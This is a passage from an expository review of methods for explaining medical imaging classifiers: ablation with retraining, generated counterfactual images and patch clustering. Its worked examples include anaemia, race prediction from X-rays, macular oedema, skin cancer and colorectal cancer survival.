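If performance drops sharply when new networks are trained without part of the image, that part held predictive information that the networks could not find elsewhere. The drop does not identify the feature, and the information may still come from a confounder. If performance drops only slightly, the rest of the image is enough to predict the outcome almost as well. The removed part may still be informative, and the original network may have used it.

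Without retraining, a small drop in performance is more informative than a large one, because it shows that the network could do without the covered part even when the images were unlike those it was trained on. A large drop could come from losing the part or from the covering itself. Covering random areas of the same size helps estimate the effect of the covering, but the breast MRI results showed that the choice of filling also matters.

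Whether a drop in AUC is large depends on how much the AUC varies between training runs. If five networks trained on intact images score between 0.79 and 0.81, a drop of 0.01 is not evidence that the model needed the removed feature. The number of patients with the outcome also matters, since an AUC based on a hundred such patients is uncertain by a few hundredths.

Researchers also cannot read a feature's coverage directly from an ablation. In the invented dataset with duplicates, the model scores 0.30 above chance with the whole image. Removing A lowers the score by 0.01, which suggests a coverage of about 3%. Keeping only A preserves 0.29, which suggests about 97%. Both calculations are correct but measure different things, so researchers who report coverage have to state which one they used.

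### Anaemia in retinal photographs

*Detecting Anemia from Retinal Fundus Images* (Mitani, Liu and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) provides a medical example in which the networks were retrained for every ablation. Anaemia is a shortage of haemoglobin, and the labels came from blood tests. The team used retinal photographs from 57,163 UK Biobank participants and kept 11,388 of the participants for validation. Networks given only the photographs detected anaemia with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for a model that used age, sex, blood pressure and similar data. For moderate anaemia, meaning haemoglobin below 11 grams per decilitre, the figures were 0.95 and 0.79.

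Doctors have long checked for anaemia by looking for paleness, for example in the nail beds or the lining of the eyelids. If the networks were also measuring the overall paleness of the retina, blurring the images should hardly matter, because a blurred pale retina is still pale. The team applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. With a standard deviation of 8 pixels on images 587 pixels across, the blur reduced the AUC for moderate anaemia from 0.92 to 0.83. The starting AUC was below 0.95 because these experiments used single networks and single eyes. The team concluded that the prediction depended on fine spatial detail.

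This is good evidence that overall paleness isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that it isn't a large part of it. Performance on the blurred photographs was still 0.33 above chance, compared with 0.42 on the sharp ones. Some of the performance that remained after blurring could also come from age and sex.

The masking experiments covered growing portions of the photograph, with three networks for each condition:

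| Part covered | Share of the image covered before performance started to fall |
|---|---|
| Top and bottom | About 80% |
| Outer rim | About 40% |
| Central circle | About 40% |
| Horizontal stripe through the middle | About 20% |

The first and last rows of the table show nearly the same division of the image from opposite sides. With 80% of the image covered from the top and bottom, the model did almost as well on the remaining middle band as on the whole photograph. When the middle was covered instead, the damage became noticeable only once the covered band reached about that size, so the outer parts must repeat much of what the band contains. A narrower central stripe, covering just 10% of the image, did lower the AUC by about 0.03, the largest loss for any mask of that size.

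Mitani and colleagues infer that fine features around the optic disc are crucial, because the stripe, which covers the disc and the macula, reduced performance more than the central circle, which covers the macula but not the disc. The argument is reasonable but indirect. The stripe also hides stretches of vessel that the circle leaves visible, and only 92 people in the validation set had moderate or severe anaemia, so small differences between masks are uncertain. Masking only the disc, and then showing the model only the disc, would test the idea more directly.

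### Photographs of the outer eye

Photographs of the front of the eye gave a different pattern for the same disease. In *Discovering novel systemic biomarkers in photos of the external eye*, Babenko, Traynis and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 151,237 such photographs from 49,015 people with diabetes, using blood and urine measurements as labels. In patients from separate clinics in Los Angeles county, the networks detected haemoglobin below 11 with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a model based on age, sex, race or ethnicity, and years with diabetes.

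To find the source, the team used software that fits one ellipse to the iris and another to the pupil. They blacked out either area, or everything outside it, and trained a new network each time. Cataract served as a positive control because it clouds the lens and shows in the pupil. As expected, removing the pupil greatly reduced performance on cataract, and removing anything else made no difference.

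For the blood and urine measurements, removing the iris or the pupil from the photographs made predictions only slightly worse. A network given only the iris or only the pupil did worse than one given the whole photograph, but generally better than the model based on patient data. The information is therefore spread across the picture, with some repetition. Turning the photographs grey most affected predictions of low haemoglobin, low albumin (a blood protein) and low calcium.

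Reducing the resolution gave the oddest result. The team shrank each image and enlarged it again so that the network's design could stay the same. Performance on all the tasks held steady down to 150 × 150 pixels and then declined. But for low haemoglobin, predictions from images of just 5 × 5 pixels were still better than predictions from patient data. Twenty-five blocks of colour can't show a blood vessel, so much of this signal must come from broad colour. In retinal images, by contrast, blurring had clearly reduced performance. In photographs from Atlanta, many with a yellowish tint, performance fell faster as resolution dropped. Doctors would find it difficult to use a colour sign that depends on the camera and lighting.

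Babenko and colleagues argue that the networks had found more than the well-known paleness of the conjunctiva (the membrane over the white of the eye), because predictions from grey photographs and from iris-only photographs were both still better than predictions from the patient data. They are probably right, though an ellipse around the iris can include a strip of the upper eyelid.

Masks can also reveal information. A black ellipse over the pupil hides its interior but leaves its outline, so a network can still measure pupil size. To check how much this could matter, the team tested pupil size alone, which gave AUCs in the low 0.60s or less. Adding it to the patient data improved the AUC by less than 0.03.

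An earlier study by the same group, *Detecting hidden signs of diabetes in external eye photographs* (Babenko, Mitani and colleagues, 2020), avoided the problem by using identical circles on every photograph. It compared networks that saw only the centre of the image with networks that saw only the rim, matching the number of visible pixels. The networks that saw the centre did better on every label, including poor blood sugar control and diabetic eye disease, and the gap was widest for cataract. However, fixed circles don't follow anatomy, so the centre included the pupil, the iris and part of the white of the eye.

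Diabetes affects pupil size, which made it an obvious candidate in that study too. Ophthalmologists outlined the pupil and iris in several thousand photographs, and the team trained software to do the same in the rest. They divided the pupil's radius by the iris's to correct for distance from the camera. Adding this ratio to the patient data typically raised the AUC by about 0.01, and by 0.03 to 0.04 for two grades of eye disease in one group of patients. The networks still did significantly better. This is stronger evidence against pupil size than a mask could provide, because the researchers could measure pupil size and test it by itself.

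None of these experiments pointed to eyeliner, which Lang and colleagues later found when they generated altered images for the low-haemoglobin model. Eyeliner lies mostly outside the pupil and iris, and it remains visible in a grey photograph. Ablation can only test the parts and properties someone thinks to remove.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, took ablation furthest but did not find a candidate signal. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the study treats as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

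Much of the ablation work used filters. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall shapes to narrow ones that carry texture and edges. If u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies of a pattern, a low-pass filter of diameter d keeps only the patterns with

√(u² + v²) ≤ d/2

and a high-pass filter keeps only the others. Reversing the transform gives an image again. The team trained new networks on the filtered images. With low-pass filters, performance dropped markedly only at a diameter of about 10, when the pictures were already badly degraded. With high-pass filters it stayed high up to a diameter of 100, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

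*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. Each row below shows a new network's score for telling White patients from the others. A network of the same design scored 0.94 on intact images.

| What the network saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image with one of nine square patches blacked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| One patch from the top row | 0.87 to 0.88 |
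| One patch from the middle row | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| One patch from the bottom row | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Only patterns between diameters 10 and 25 | 0.86 |
| Only patterns between diameters 125 and 150 | 0.75 |
| Everything except patterns between diameters 10 and 150 | 0.82 |

The patches are highly redundant, since no single patch is necessary and each of several is nearly sufficient on its own. The published paper says that one patch is usually almost as good as the whole image, which fits the top row but not the bottom one.

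The results rule out several simple explanations. A hospital's marker in one corner of the film can't be the source, because the networks did well with any one corner removed and with only the central patch. Bone density was another candidate, since earlier research had found average differences between Black and White patients. The team capped brightness at 60% to remove detail in the brightest areas, and new networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible. Neither fine texture nor coarse shape is a complete explanation, because networks could do without either one.

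Some of the study's lower scores deserve less weight because they came from tests without retraining. The original networks scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred images, but new networks trained on images shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels scored 0.81 to 0.84, so a good deal of information survives the loss of detail. In the earlier version, placing black rectangles over the areas that Grad-CAM highlighted reduced the AUC for Black and White patients from 0.94 to 0.79, but the rectangles themselves may have caused part of that fall.

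Gichoya and colleagues state that they could not isolate the features responsible, whether by location, level of detail or known differences between the groups. Ablation ruled out candidate features but did not identify one that a radiologist could measure. The signal may also differ between types of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, apparently through known confounders. In chest X-rays, a model given only age, sex, disease and body size predicted race with an AUC of just 0.65, so those confounders leave most of the X-ray result unexplained.

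## Generated counterfactual images: what would change the prediction

A counterfactual image is a generated version of a real input, altered so that the model's prediction changes. It can show what the feature is, which attribution maps and ablation do not. Suppose a network estimates a 30% chance of high blood pressure from a retinal photograph and 70% from an altered copy. If the only difference is that the arterioles are narrower in the copy, a doctor can find the feature by comparing the two pictures, even if nobody had thought of arterioles beforehand.

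### The objective

For a real image x, a model f and a target prediction t, a typical method looks for the new image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(x′) = a × gap(f(x′), t) + b × distance(x′, x) + c × unrealism(x′)

The gap is the difference between the model's output for the new image and the target. Without this term, the method would return the original image unchanged. The distance between the new image and the original is often the average difference between corresponding pixels. Without the distance term, the method could return a photograph of somebody else's retina, which would differ from the original in many ways unrelated to the prediction.

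The last term penalises images that don't look like real ones. It is needed because image networks respond to faint patterns, spread over many pixels, that people can't see. Adding such a pattern can produce an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original but reverses the prediction. This image satisfies the first two terms, but a doctor can't learn anything from it.

No simple formula measures realism, so researchers train another network to estimate it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks are trained against each other until the generator's images are hard to recognise as fakes.

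Many different images would change a prediction, and the weights a, b and c partly determine which one the method generates. Researchers often set these weights by eye.

### Translating between two groups of photographs

Diabetic macular oedema is a swelling of the macula that can cause blindness. Doctors diagnose it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in depth. Screening programmes mostly use flat photographs, in which graders look for yellow fatty deposits (hard exudates) that often accompany the swelling. Earlier research had found that a network trained on the graders' readings detected the condition with an AUC of 0.74. The same network reached 0.85 when it was trained on the same photographs with labels from the scans. So the photographs contained a signal that the graders were missing.

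Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, tried to identify that signal, using 7,072 photographs with matching scans. Ablation with retraining and Grad-CAM both pointed to the macula, but neither showed what was different about it. The team then trained a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate between two groups of images without needing before-and-after pictures of the same eye. Generator g turns a photograph x without the swelling into one with it, and generator f turns a photograph y with the swelling into one without it. Training minimises

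L = L_GAN(g) + L_GAN(f) + λ × (E‖f(g(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖g(f(y)) − y‖₁)

The first two terms reward translations that look like real members of the other group. The bracketed part, called cycle consistency, requires that translating an image to the other group and back restores the original, which discourages needless changes to the vessels or the optic disc. The team also gave the generators a direct path from input to output, so they could copy most pixels and learn only the changes.

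The team deliberately left the classifier's prediction out of this objective. A CycleGAN can hide information in faint patterns, and a generator trained together with the classifier might encode the class in a pattern that only the classifier can detect. The team therefore trained a classifier separately from the CycleGAN and used it to evaluate the translations of 200 photographs. If the translations swapped the two groups perfectly, the classifier's AUC would fall from 0.85 to 0.15. The AUC did fall, and it fell further when the team passed each photograph through the same generator again, up to four times.

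Repeated translation also made the changes large enough to see. Translating images toward oedema added exudates and brightened the fovea, while translating them away from it faded the exudates and darkened the fovea. The exudates were expected. People could see the change in brightness only after several passes, and best as an animation, although a single pass was enough to shift the classifier's prediction. The team thinks the darkening accentuates the natural dip at the centre of the fovea, which is plausible because swelling would tend to fill in the dip.

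To define the new feature in measurable terms, the researchers then drew ten concentric circles around the fovea in each real photograph, averaged the red, green and blue values within each circle, and trained small classifiers on those 30 numbers.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Colour averages around the fovea | 0.763 |
| Presence or absence of hard exudates | 0.741 |
| Both | 0.822 |
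| The photograph itself (the original type of network) | 0.847 |

The two named features score 0.322 above chance and the network scores 0.347 above chance, so the features cover about 93% of the network's performance above chance. A version of the network that was also trained to predict other patient data scored 0.89, or 0.39 above chance, and the features cover about 83% of that.

Researchers rarely turn a generated picture into a measurement and report how much it explains, as they did here. Still, the scores come from the tuning set, which also supplied the 200 photographs for checking the translations, so they are not a clean test on held-out data. The thirty colour averages can also pick up more than the brightening that suggested them, such as yellow exudates near the fovea or differences between cameras. A single number fixed in advance, such as the brightness of the fovea relative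 to its surroundings, would have been a stricter test.

### StylEx: one change at a time

A CycleGAN makes all its changes at once, so a striking change can draw attention away from a faint one. StylEx, which Lang and colleagues used to find the arterioles and the eyeliner, separates the changes. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generator that produces an image from a long list of numbers called style coordinates, each of which tends to control one visual property.

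An ordinary StyleGAN2 has no particular reason to reproduce subtle signs of disease. Lang and colleagues therefore added an encoder E, which compresses a real image x into a code from which the generator G rebuilds it, and appended the classifier's prediction C(x) to that code. If x̂ stands for the rebuilt copy, the encoder and the generator trained together to minimise

L = L_adv + 0.1 × L_rec + 0.1 × L_cls

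L_rec = |x − x̂| + LPIPS(x, x̂)

L_cls = KL(C(x), C(x̂))

L_adv is the usual GAN term for realism. L_rec compares the copy with the original pixel by pixel and through LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that uses the inner activations of an image network. L_cls measures the difference between the classifier's predictions for the copy and the original. If the generator left out a sign that the classifier relies on, the prediction would shift and this term would grow, so the generator has to learn to draw that sign.

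The generator was not trained to change the prediction, so the team searched afterward for style coordinates that do. They dropped the first 2,048 of its 5,952 coordinates because these tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They then took 1,000 images, half from each class, raised and lowered each remaining coordinate by four standard deviations, and counted the images in which the predicted probability moved by more than 0.15. A coordinate became a candidate attribute if this happened in more than about 10% of the images in each class, or more than about 20% in one. It also had to push the prediction in a consistent direction.

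The team adjusted the 10% by hand for each classifier until about ten attributes remained, so the number of attributes doesn't indicate how many features a classifier uses. Moving a coordinate by four standard deviations may also make some images unlike anything in the data. If the coordinate follows a bell curve, only about one image in 30,000 lies that far above the average. A classifier's response to such altered images is a poor guide to how it classifies images from real patients.

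Lang and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks and three types of image. The last column of the table lists attributes that raised the prediction and matched signs doctors already knew, which makes them positive controls.

| Image | Label | AUC | Known sign recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes of clouding that spread across the lens; a dimmer red reflex (the glow of light returning from the retina) |
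| Outer eye | Haemoglobin below 11 | 0.79 | Less prominent vessels in the conjunctiva |
| Outer eye | Poor blood sugar control | 0.70 | None |
| Retina | Systolic pressure of 140 or more | 0.78 | Narrower arterioles |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 | Wider veins |
| Retina | Sex | 0.94 | None |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart; wider shadow around the aorta |
| Chest X-ray | Race | 0.96 | None |

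The cataract and heart results are the firmest, because these signs partly define the label. A good classifier should use them, so a method that missed them would be suspect. Finding narrow arterioles and wide veins is a closer test of the real task, because nobody diagnoses high blood pressure or smoking from them, although earlier studies had linked them to both.

Even so, the controls don't measure how often StylEx misses a sign. The team did not publish a list of known signs in advance and count how many the method recovered. The reviewers knew the label when they described each attribute. One expert in each field had also chosen which attributes to discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible, which favours familiar signs. The team intended to explain only classifiers with an AUC above about 0.8, but four of the eight fell below that, two of them close to 0.70.

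### Diffusion models for the retina

Much of the recent work replaces GANs with diffusion models. Training adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and teaches a network to undo each step. The trained network can turn pure noise into a realistic new image. To make a counterfactual, researchers add a limited amount of noise to a real photograph and steer how the network removes it.

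Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, generated counterfactual images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that shows as small bulges in the vessels, bleeding and exudates. They used 92,745 photographs from 27,926 people. Graders supplied the labels, so the study mainly tests the method on visible signs. Each denoising step applies all three parts of the general objective: the diffusion model moves the picture towards realistic photographs, the classifier's gradient moves it towards the target label, and a distance penalty keeps it close to the original. Denoising starts from a version of the original that is only halfway to pure noise, which also helps to preserve it.

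When the team used an ordinary classifier's gradient to generate "diseased" versions of healthy eyes, many looked almost the same as the originals. The team therefore trained a second, robust classifier on images that included adversarial examples, which made it less sensitive to faint patterns. Its gradients produced clear lesions, but it was less accurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) of 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary classifier. The final method used the robust classifier's gradient, restricted to directions close to the ordinary classifier's. This is a sensible compromise, but the resulting images no longer explain the ordinary classifier alone, because they also depend on the robust one.

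The team also varied the weight on the distance penalty and checked how often the classifier's label changed as intended:

| Weight on distance | Healthy to diseased, label changed | Diseased to healthy, label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 94.0% |

At a weight of 0.2, the lesions disappeared completely, but the blood vessels also changed heavily. A researcher who did not know what retinopathy looks like could have mistaken the altered vessels for part of the disease. The team settled on 0.5 and describes choosing between 0.3 and 0.5 as a matter of judgement.

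Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then tried to pick out the generated photograph from sets of three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The ophthalmologists picked out images from an older method, which used no diffusion model, 90.4% of the time. In a second test, five ophthalmologists correctly graded 81% of real photographs and 78% of generated ones. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the team had chosen 20 generated pictures that most participants had already mistaken for real ones, and because the confidence interval is wide.

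The method did worse with severe retinopathy, which was scarce in the training data, and with OCT scans. Ophthalmologists spotted two-thirds of the "healthy" scans the model had made from diseased ones. The model filled the fluid pockets with plausible tissue but left the retina too thick.

Another weakness of steering is that the classifier has to process half-noisy images, which ordinary classifiers aren't trained on. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) consider it fragile to rely on an external noise-tolerant classifier. They instead build the classifier into the generator, through a layer of concepts that people can interpret. This may suit familiar diseases better than unknown signs, because a feature that nobody has named is unlikely to be among the concepts.

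### Diffusion models for tumour slides

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, avoid the noisy-image problem in a different way. Their system, MoPaDi, first compresses a small square of a tumour slide, called a tile, into a vector z of 512 numbers. The classifier works on these vectors, so the system can alter the vector and leave the noise alone:

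d = ∂s(z)/∂z

ẑ = z + α × 512 × d

x′ = D(x_T, ẑ)

Here s is the classifier's score for the target class, d is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and α is the step size. The decoder D, which is the diffusion model, rebuilds the tile from the altered vector and x_T, a noise version of the original tile that preserves much of its remaining detail. Increasing α produces a series of images that shift gradually towards the target class.

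The most relevant test concerned microsatellite instability, a result of faulty DNA repair, in colorectal cancer. The labels came from genetic data, not from a pathologist's reading of the slide. The classifier was mediocre, with an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on frozen tissue from other patients. When MoPaDi altered tiles to shift the prediction towards instability, glands broke up, growth became more solid and mucus increased. Cell-counting software also found more immune cells. These changes match what pathologists already knew about these tumours, so the test is another positive control. The review could hardly have revealed a new feature, because the three pathologists who examined the series ticked features on a prepared list.

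Many of the generated tiles also changed colour, which suggested that the classifier had picked up differences in staining between hospitals. To measure how much this mattered, the team made two hybrids of each pair. One had the original tissue structure with the new stain, and the other had the new structure with the original stain. The contribution of structure is the average effect of changing it under each stain:

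φ_structure = ½ × [s(new structure, old stain) − s(old, old) + s(new, new) − s(old structure, new stain)]

Swapping the roles gives the contribution of stain, and the contributions of structure and stain add up to the whole change. For shifts towards instability in 108 patients, the score rose by a median of 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from stain. The split is approximate because the software that transfers stains cannot separate them perfectly from structure, but the difference is large enough that stain is unlikely to be the main explanation.

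Three classifiers built on other networks also shifted their predictions in the intended direction when given the altered tiles. The changes MoPaDi made are therefore unlikely to have exploited a weakness specific to one classifier. A shared confounder is still possible, because all three were trained on the same patients.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) is the largest systematic reading of counterfactual images in this group of studies. It covers five dermatology classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research, and one was modeled on the winner of a public competition. The team trained ten image generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection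 contained ordinary clinical photographs, and the other contained dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

Each generator G receives an image and a target c, one of ten ranges for the predicted probability of malignancy, and minimises

L = L_GAN + 3 × L_rec + L_f

The loss term L_f penalises predictions outside the target range. L_rec penalises the generator if it fails to reproduce the image when the target matches the current prediction, or to restore the image after changing it to match another target. The original method gave L_rec a weight of 100, which the team lowered until they could see the differences between the original and generated images.

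They also changed the discriminator. The original one compared each generated image with real images that received the same prediction. If photographs rated malignant often include a ruler, a generator trained that way may add rulers to make its images look real, even if the classifier ignores rulers. The new discriminator compares generated images with all real images, so the generator is less likely to add anything that doesn't change the prediction.

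The team made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of every starting image and compared the two with each other, so any flaw that the generator adds to all its pictures should appear in both. They kept 92 clinical and 100 dermoscopic starting images for which all five classifiers yielded usable pairs, for a total of 960 pairs. Two dermatologists reviewed the pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which version was which or which classifier it came from. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new terms. Both dermatologists were co-authors, but the blinding removes the most obvious way their expectations could have affected their descriptions.

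Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually went with the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. Other differences had little to do with the lesion. In dermoscopic images, hair on the surrounding skin usually went with the benign version. Pinker skin moved some classifiers' predictions towards benign and others' towards malignant.

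Colour is easy to alter without a generator, so the team checked the last finding directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved the output of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and that of another, Scanoma, towards malignant, as the counterfactual images had indicated. The largest average change in output was 0.17. This is strong evidence for the model claim about colour. The team had no equally precise way to alter most of the other features, such as the pattern of pigment, so the evidence for those depends on the generators.

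How often dermatologists noticed a feature also doesn't measure how much it matters to the classifier. They could miss a subtle change that shifts a prediction a lot, and a feature that few patients have will appear in few image pairs.

### How generated images mislead

**One generated change can combine several real ones.** DeGrave and colleagues often saw darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions. This could represent darker skin, dimmer lighting or a camera setting, and the generator may have learned them as a single change because they look alike in photographs. StylEx reduces this problem but cannot rule it out, since one style coordinate may still alter two properties. Researchers can detect the problem by measuring whether other properties, such as overall brightness or vessel width, change along with the named one. To separate the properties, they can alter each one alone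 by a fixed rule, as in the colour test.

**The generator can add details of its own.** A generator learns what usually appears together in its training images and fills gaps to match. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used their system to generate images of advanced retinopathy, it mostly added the small lesions that were common in the data and never produced the clouding and bleeding into the eye that occur in some advanced cases. Such details tend to appear even when the generator rebuilds an image without any requested change, so researchers should compare the altered image with this rebuilt copy as well as with the original. Retraining the generator is another useful check. DeGrave and colleagues found that retrained generators varied the same features, which suggests that their main findings did not depend on one training run.

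*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a method that works out the change from the classifier alone, without a separate generator. The images may be less realistic without a generator, because a classifier learns only to tell images apart. Whether clinicians find them useful is still an open question.

**Some changes affect the prediction without showing a real sign.** A change is suspect if it shifts the prediction a lot without a visible difference between the images. But a real sign can also be almost invisible, as the brightening of the fovea was. An independently trained classifier helps to tell them apart, because a real sign should change its prediction too, while a pattern tailored to another network often won't. This check isn't perfect, since adversarial patterns sometimes work on several networks. Amplifying the change also helps: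 the fovea became visibly brighter with each pass, and a doctor could recognise the change.

**Generated images can look unrealistic, or look real and still be wrong.** Blurred patches, droplet-shaped marks and vessels that lead nowhere are easy to spot, and DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists removed such images before the analysis. Four raters took 41.7% of MoPaDi's generated tiles for real, yet some lung tumour tiles kept clear signs of their original cancer type after the classifier's prediction had switched to the other type. This may be informative, because it suggests that the classifier did not need those signs. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) examines how an edited retina can look real but no longer look like the same person's. Realism tests with experts catch images that look artificial, but they cannot show that an image is right for a particular patient.

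**Experts may see a change and be unable to describe it.** Lang and colleagues report attributes that were plainly visible in the animations but that experts could not put into words or explain. When this happens, experts agree that two images differ but give vague or conflicting descriptions. A truly new sign is likely to look unfamiliar, so choosing attributes for their clarity and plausibility, as StylEx's reviewers did, may discard the most interesting ones. Measuring the change with software before asking experts to name it would keep these attributes under consideration.

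### From the model to the patient

A sound counterfactual image supports a claim about the model because it shows that the model responds to the change. It supports a claim about patients only indirectly, and only if the model predicts well on held-out data and the feature, measured in real images by a fixed rule, is associated with the outcome in the direction the altered image suggested. Narayanaswamy and colleagues came closest to meeting these conditions, since they averaged colours in real photographs and the averages predicted the scan results. Measuring a feature in generated images shows only what the generator did.

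Counterfactual images can mislead doctors when the classifier predicts badly. ModelDerm, which was trained only on clinical photographs, was the least accurate of the five dermatology classifiers on dermoscopic images. On those images, darker lesions lowered its predicted chance of melanoma. The counterfactual images probably showed correctly how ModelDerm made its predictions, but a doctor who took them as facts about melanoma would have concluded that darker lesions are less likely to be melanoma, which is the opposite of what dermatologists know.

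Counterfactual images can mislead even when the model is accurate. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset, the model used uninformative features to cancel noise, so changing one of those features would change the prediction even though the groups do not differ in it. Similarly, a network might compare the brightness of the fovea with that of the whole retinal photograph to correct for the camera flash. Darkening the background would then raise the predicted chance of oedema, even if patients with and without oedema have equally bright backgrounds.

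A counterfactual image also does not show what causes the disease. The difference f(x′) − f(x) measures how a program's output changes when someone alters its input, whereas the process claim concerns what happens to patients when someone alters the feature in their bodies. A photograph only records the state of the body at one moment, so brightening the fovea or erasing exudates in it does not change the patient's retina or treat their diabetes. Lang and colleagues and Žigutytė and colleagues both state that their methods do not establish causes in patients.

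A generated counterfactual image shows what would change a model's prediction. It is easy to misread because "counterfactual" in medicine usually refers to what would have happened to a patient under different circumstances. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that doctors could use their images to show patients what good or poor blood sugar control would do to their eyes. But their system learned from differences between photographs with and without retinopathy, and its training data didn't show how a particular eye changes when blood sugar improves. Its images can illustrate what retinopathy looks like, but not how treatment would change a particular eye. Predicting that would require photographs of the same eyes over time, preferably from a randomized trial.

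## Grouping image patches and internal features: the colon cancer case

Pathologists assess a tumour by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. A scan of one slide can be more than 100,000 pixels on each side, and a patient usually has several slides. An attribution map of such a scan highlights many separate spots without showing what they have in common, and a counterfactual image typically covers one small square of tissue. *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes how Wulczyn and Liu's team at Google had this problem with a model that predicts survival in colorectal cancer. Common explanation methods gave no clear insights, so the team cut the slides into small squares, called patches, sorted patches from many patients into groups that looked alike, and checked which groups received the highest risk scores.

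### From patches to a risk score

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed the model on slides from 3,652 patients at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. All had stage II cancer, which has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, or stage III cancer, which has reached the lymph nodes. Better predictions would be useful because chemotherapy after surgery helps only some stage II patients and can have serious side effects. The labels were the dates of death for patients whose recorded cause of death was colorectal cancer.

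A first network, trained on pathologists' outlines, located the tumour on each slide. Software then cut the tumour areas into patches about half a millimetre wide. For each patient, a second network received 16 random patches at a time, turned each patch into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and converted the average into a risk score f(X). Training adjusted the weights to make this product as large as possible:

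∏ᵢ [ exp f(Xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(Xⱼ) ]

The product runs over the patients i who died of the cancer. Each sum runs over all the patients j whom the researchers were still following when patient i died, including patient i. If three such patients have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the model gives the first a probability of e² / (e² + 2), or 79%, of being the one who dies. Training therefore pushes the scores of patients who die early above the scores of those who outlive them. Each label describes a whole patient and doesn't show which patches matter.

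The finished model scored every tumour patch. Its AUC for death from colorectal cancer within five years was 0.70 in 1,239 held-out patients from the same period and 0.69 in 738 patients from later years. Adding the score to nine standard facts, such as age, tumour grade and lymph node status, raised the AUC by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second. These gains are modest, but the nine facts explained only 18% of the variance in the model's scores, so the model was responding mostly to something not in the standard pathology report.

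### Sorting the patches

To group the patches, the team used a separate network trained to identify everyday photographs that look alike. The network turned each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar-looking patches. The team then ran k-means on the embeddings of 100,000 tumour patches from the training patients. This algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each patch to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps until the result barely changes. The team tried values of k from 10 to 500 and chose 200, which gave the best fit to the risk scores of the patients set aside for tuning.

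Each patient in the validation sets could now be described by 200 percentages, one for the share of tumour patches in each cluster. A linear regression compared these percentages with the model's scores:

risk score ≈ a + Σₖ bₖ × (percentage of patches in cluster k)

The clusters explained 73% of the variance in the scores in the first validation set and 80% in the second. Ten of the clusters alone explained 57% and 61%.

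These figures measure how well the clusters explain the model's scores, not survival, so they could be perfect even for a useless model. They are still impressive, because the network used to form the clusters had learned nothing about cancer or survival. However, the team fitted the regression separately in each validation set. No pathologist could learn 200 patterns, so the ten-cluster figures are a better guide to how much of the model people could understand.

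A different embedding would group the patches differently. *Self-supervised learning reveals clinically relevant histomorphological patterns for therapeutic strategies* (2025) describes an embedding trained on colon cancer slides instead of everyday photographs. It produced 47 clusters, which still predicted survival on 1,213 slides from an independent clinical trial. Many of the differences between the clusters were in the stroma, the connective tissue around the tumour cells.

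Wulczyn and colleagues also ran the survival model on single patches and averaged the scores within each cluster. For comparison, pathologists marked several known warning signs on 161 slides.

| Tissue in the patch | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring cluster | 2.76 |
| Tumour cells inside small vessels | 1.03 |
| Second-highest cluster | 0.97 |
| Tumour cells along nerves | 0.75 |
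| Single cells or tiny groups breaking off inside the tumour (budding) | 0.33 |
| Polyps | −0.86 |

The known signs act as a positive control. Invasion of vessels and nerves scored high and polyps scored low, as a pathologist would expect. The top cluster scored far above all of them.

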